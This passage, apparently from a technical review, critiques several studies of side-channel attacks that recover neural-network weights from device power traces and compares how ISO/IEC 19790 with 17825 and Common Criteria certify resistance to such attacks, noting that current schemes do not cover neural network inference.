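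The team gave its attacker one kind of help that the threat model doesn't mention. The attack recognises operations by comparing pieces of the trace with known patterns. The team tried several thresholds for a match and kept the one that produced the fewest errors, but counting errors requires knowing which pixels the device treated as important, and this attacker doesn't know that. An attacker could choose the threshold on a programmable copy of the device, but then the table's "none listed" for practice devices would be wrong. The paper also doesn't report how many errors remained. The abstract slightly overstates the attack's scope by describing the target as the first eight weights of each neuron, though the attack left out the first of the eight.

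Mikulec and colleagues describe their measurements precisely, including how many points they analysed and why they discarded the rest. The main problem is that they did not run a control with shuffling off, which would have shown whether the same points leaked without protection and how much shuffling reduced the leakage. They could also have checked how often each test gives a false alarm by dividing traces at random, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did.

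The paper doesn't state a detectable effect size for either test. At the threshold of 4.5, a t-test with its 50,000 traces has only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 at any one point. The t-test's failure to find a leak is therefore weak evidence that the average readings were the same. However, the paper suggests that the leakage lies partly in other properties of the distribution.

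Fillo and colleagues disclose the limits of their experiment, including the use of one board for both phases. But their abstract gives only the trace counts from random selections, which are lower than the 446 traces the attack needed when they were taken in the order of recording. Other researchers are likely to cite the lower figures. If the team had released the traces, others could have run an unprofiled attack on the same data and found out how much the profile helped.

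### Conformance testing and attack-based certification

A certification scheme has to give a verdict, while a research paper can leave readers to judge the evidence. Two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 and Common Criteria, lead to quite different kinds of verdict. Under ISO/IEC 19790, which covers cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys), laboratories run prescribed tests, and the module passes or fails. For side channels, Common Criteria laboratories attack the product and rate how much effort a successful attack takes.

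Of the four security levels in ISO/IEC 19790, only levels 3 and 4 require protection against side-channel attacks. ISO/IEC 17825 supplies the tests for these levels. ISO (2024) calls the approach "push-button", meaning that the tests are sound, repeatable and of moderate cost. Manufacturers can buy the standard and run the tests themselves before paying a laboratory. But the tests follow a fixed procedure, whereas the attacks that exposed the weaknesses of shuffling and skipping were adapted to those countermeasures.

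A national authority can also substitute its own rules. In the United States, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020) replaced the annex of ISO/IEC 19790 on approved side-channel tests. Schaffer's draft revision (2021) went out for public comment, and NIST, the US standards agency, was still working on it in January 2025. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that passing the ISO tests will satisfy the American programme.

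Laboratories in the European Union's Common Criteria scheme rate attacks using *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024, last revised December 2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It explains how to calculate the total effort behind an attack on a smart card or similar device. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, the method has its own rating tables and treats identifying an attack as a separate phase. That separation would suit neural networks, because building a profile may take months while using it on the next device takes minutes.

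The verdict is then a level of resistance. *prEN 50764* (2026), a draft European standard for smart-card platforms, links the Common Criteria levels AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 to attackers with moderate and high potential, respectively. A product that reaches one of these levels may still leak, but the laboratory found no practical attack within the corresponding effort. This claim is easier to defend than a claim of no leakage, though it depends on the laboratory's skill and the attacks it tries.

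| | ISO/IEC 19790 with 17825 | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory does | Runs fixed statistical and other tests | Tries known attacks and adapts them to the product |
| Verdict | Pass or fail at a security level | Resistance up to a rated amount of effort |
| Public | Test methods and criteria, for a fee | Rating method and requirements for types of product |
| Not public | Little about the method itself | The agreed list of relevant attacks, as of 2019 |
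| Main risk | The test misses what it wasn't designed to find | The laboratory misses a better attack |

The unpublished list comes from JHAS, an expert group that decides which attacks laboratories should consider. Whitnall and Oswald criticised this secrecy in 2019, arguing that public standards help good practice spread. They also doubted that laboratories could keep testing every effective attack as the number of attacks grew. Keeping the list private may deny attackers some help, though most methods in the research literature are public anyway.

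Other parts of the system are public. The *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (BSI, 2026) sets out requirements for security chips. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales developed the requirements together, and BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, certified the profile. PSA Certified, a separate scheme for chips in connected devices, publishes a description of the attacks in scope, most recently in GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025). An attack-based scheme can therefore publish the kinds of attack it considers.

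### Coverage of neural networks

As of December 2026, no certification scheme in operation appears to have side-channel tests written for neural networks. ISO/IEC 17825 ties its tests to the cryptographic functions listed in ISO/IEC 19790, which do not include neural network inference. A laboratory could use the standard's t-test, but would have to decide for itself which weights or inputs to vary and which layers to measure. The time limits would also be a problem, because the 2016 edition allowed at most 24 hours of recording per test, and Dubey and colleagues needed a week for their 2 million traces.

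PSA Certified (2024) evaluates a chip's "root of trust", the component that provides trusted functions to the rest of the system. The evaluation doesn't cover a network running outside that component. Even on a chip with strong protection for its encryption keys, the code that multiplies the weights may have none, so the chip's certification doesn't show that the model is safe.

Common Criteria is more flexible because it lets manufacturers define what a product protects and against whom. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), a talk scheduled for the International Common Criteria Conference in October, proposes a modular set of requirements for machine-learning systems, using vulnerability analysis and penetration testing. The abstract doesn't mention side channels. Adding them would require agreement on questions that smart-card evaluators rarely face, such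 as how accurate a stolen copy must be for the attack to count as successful, and whether a product fails if an attacker recovers a single weight.
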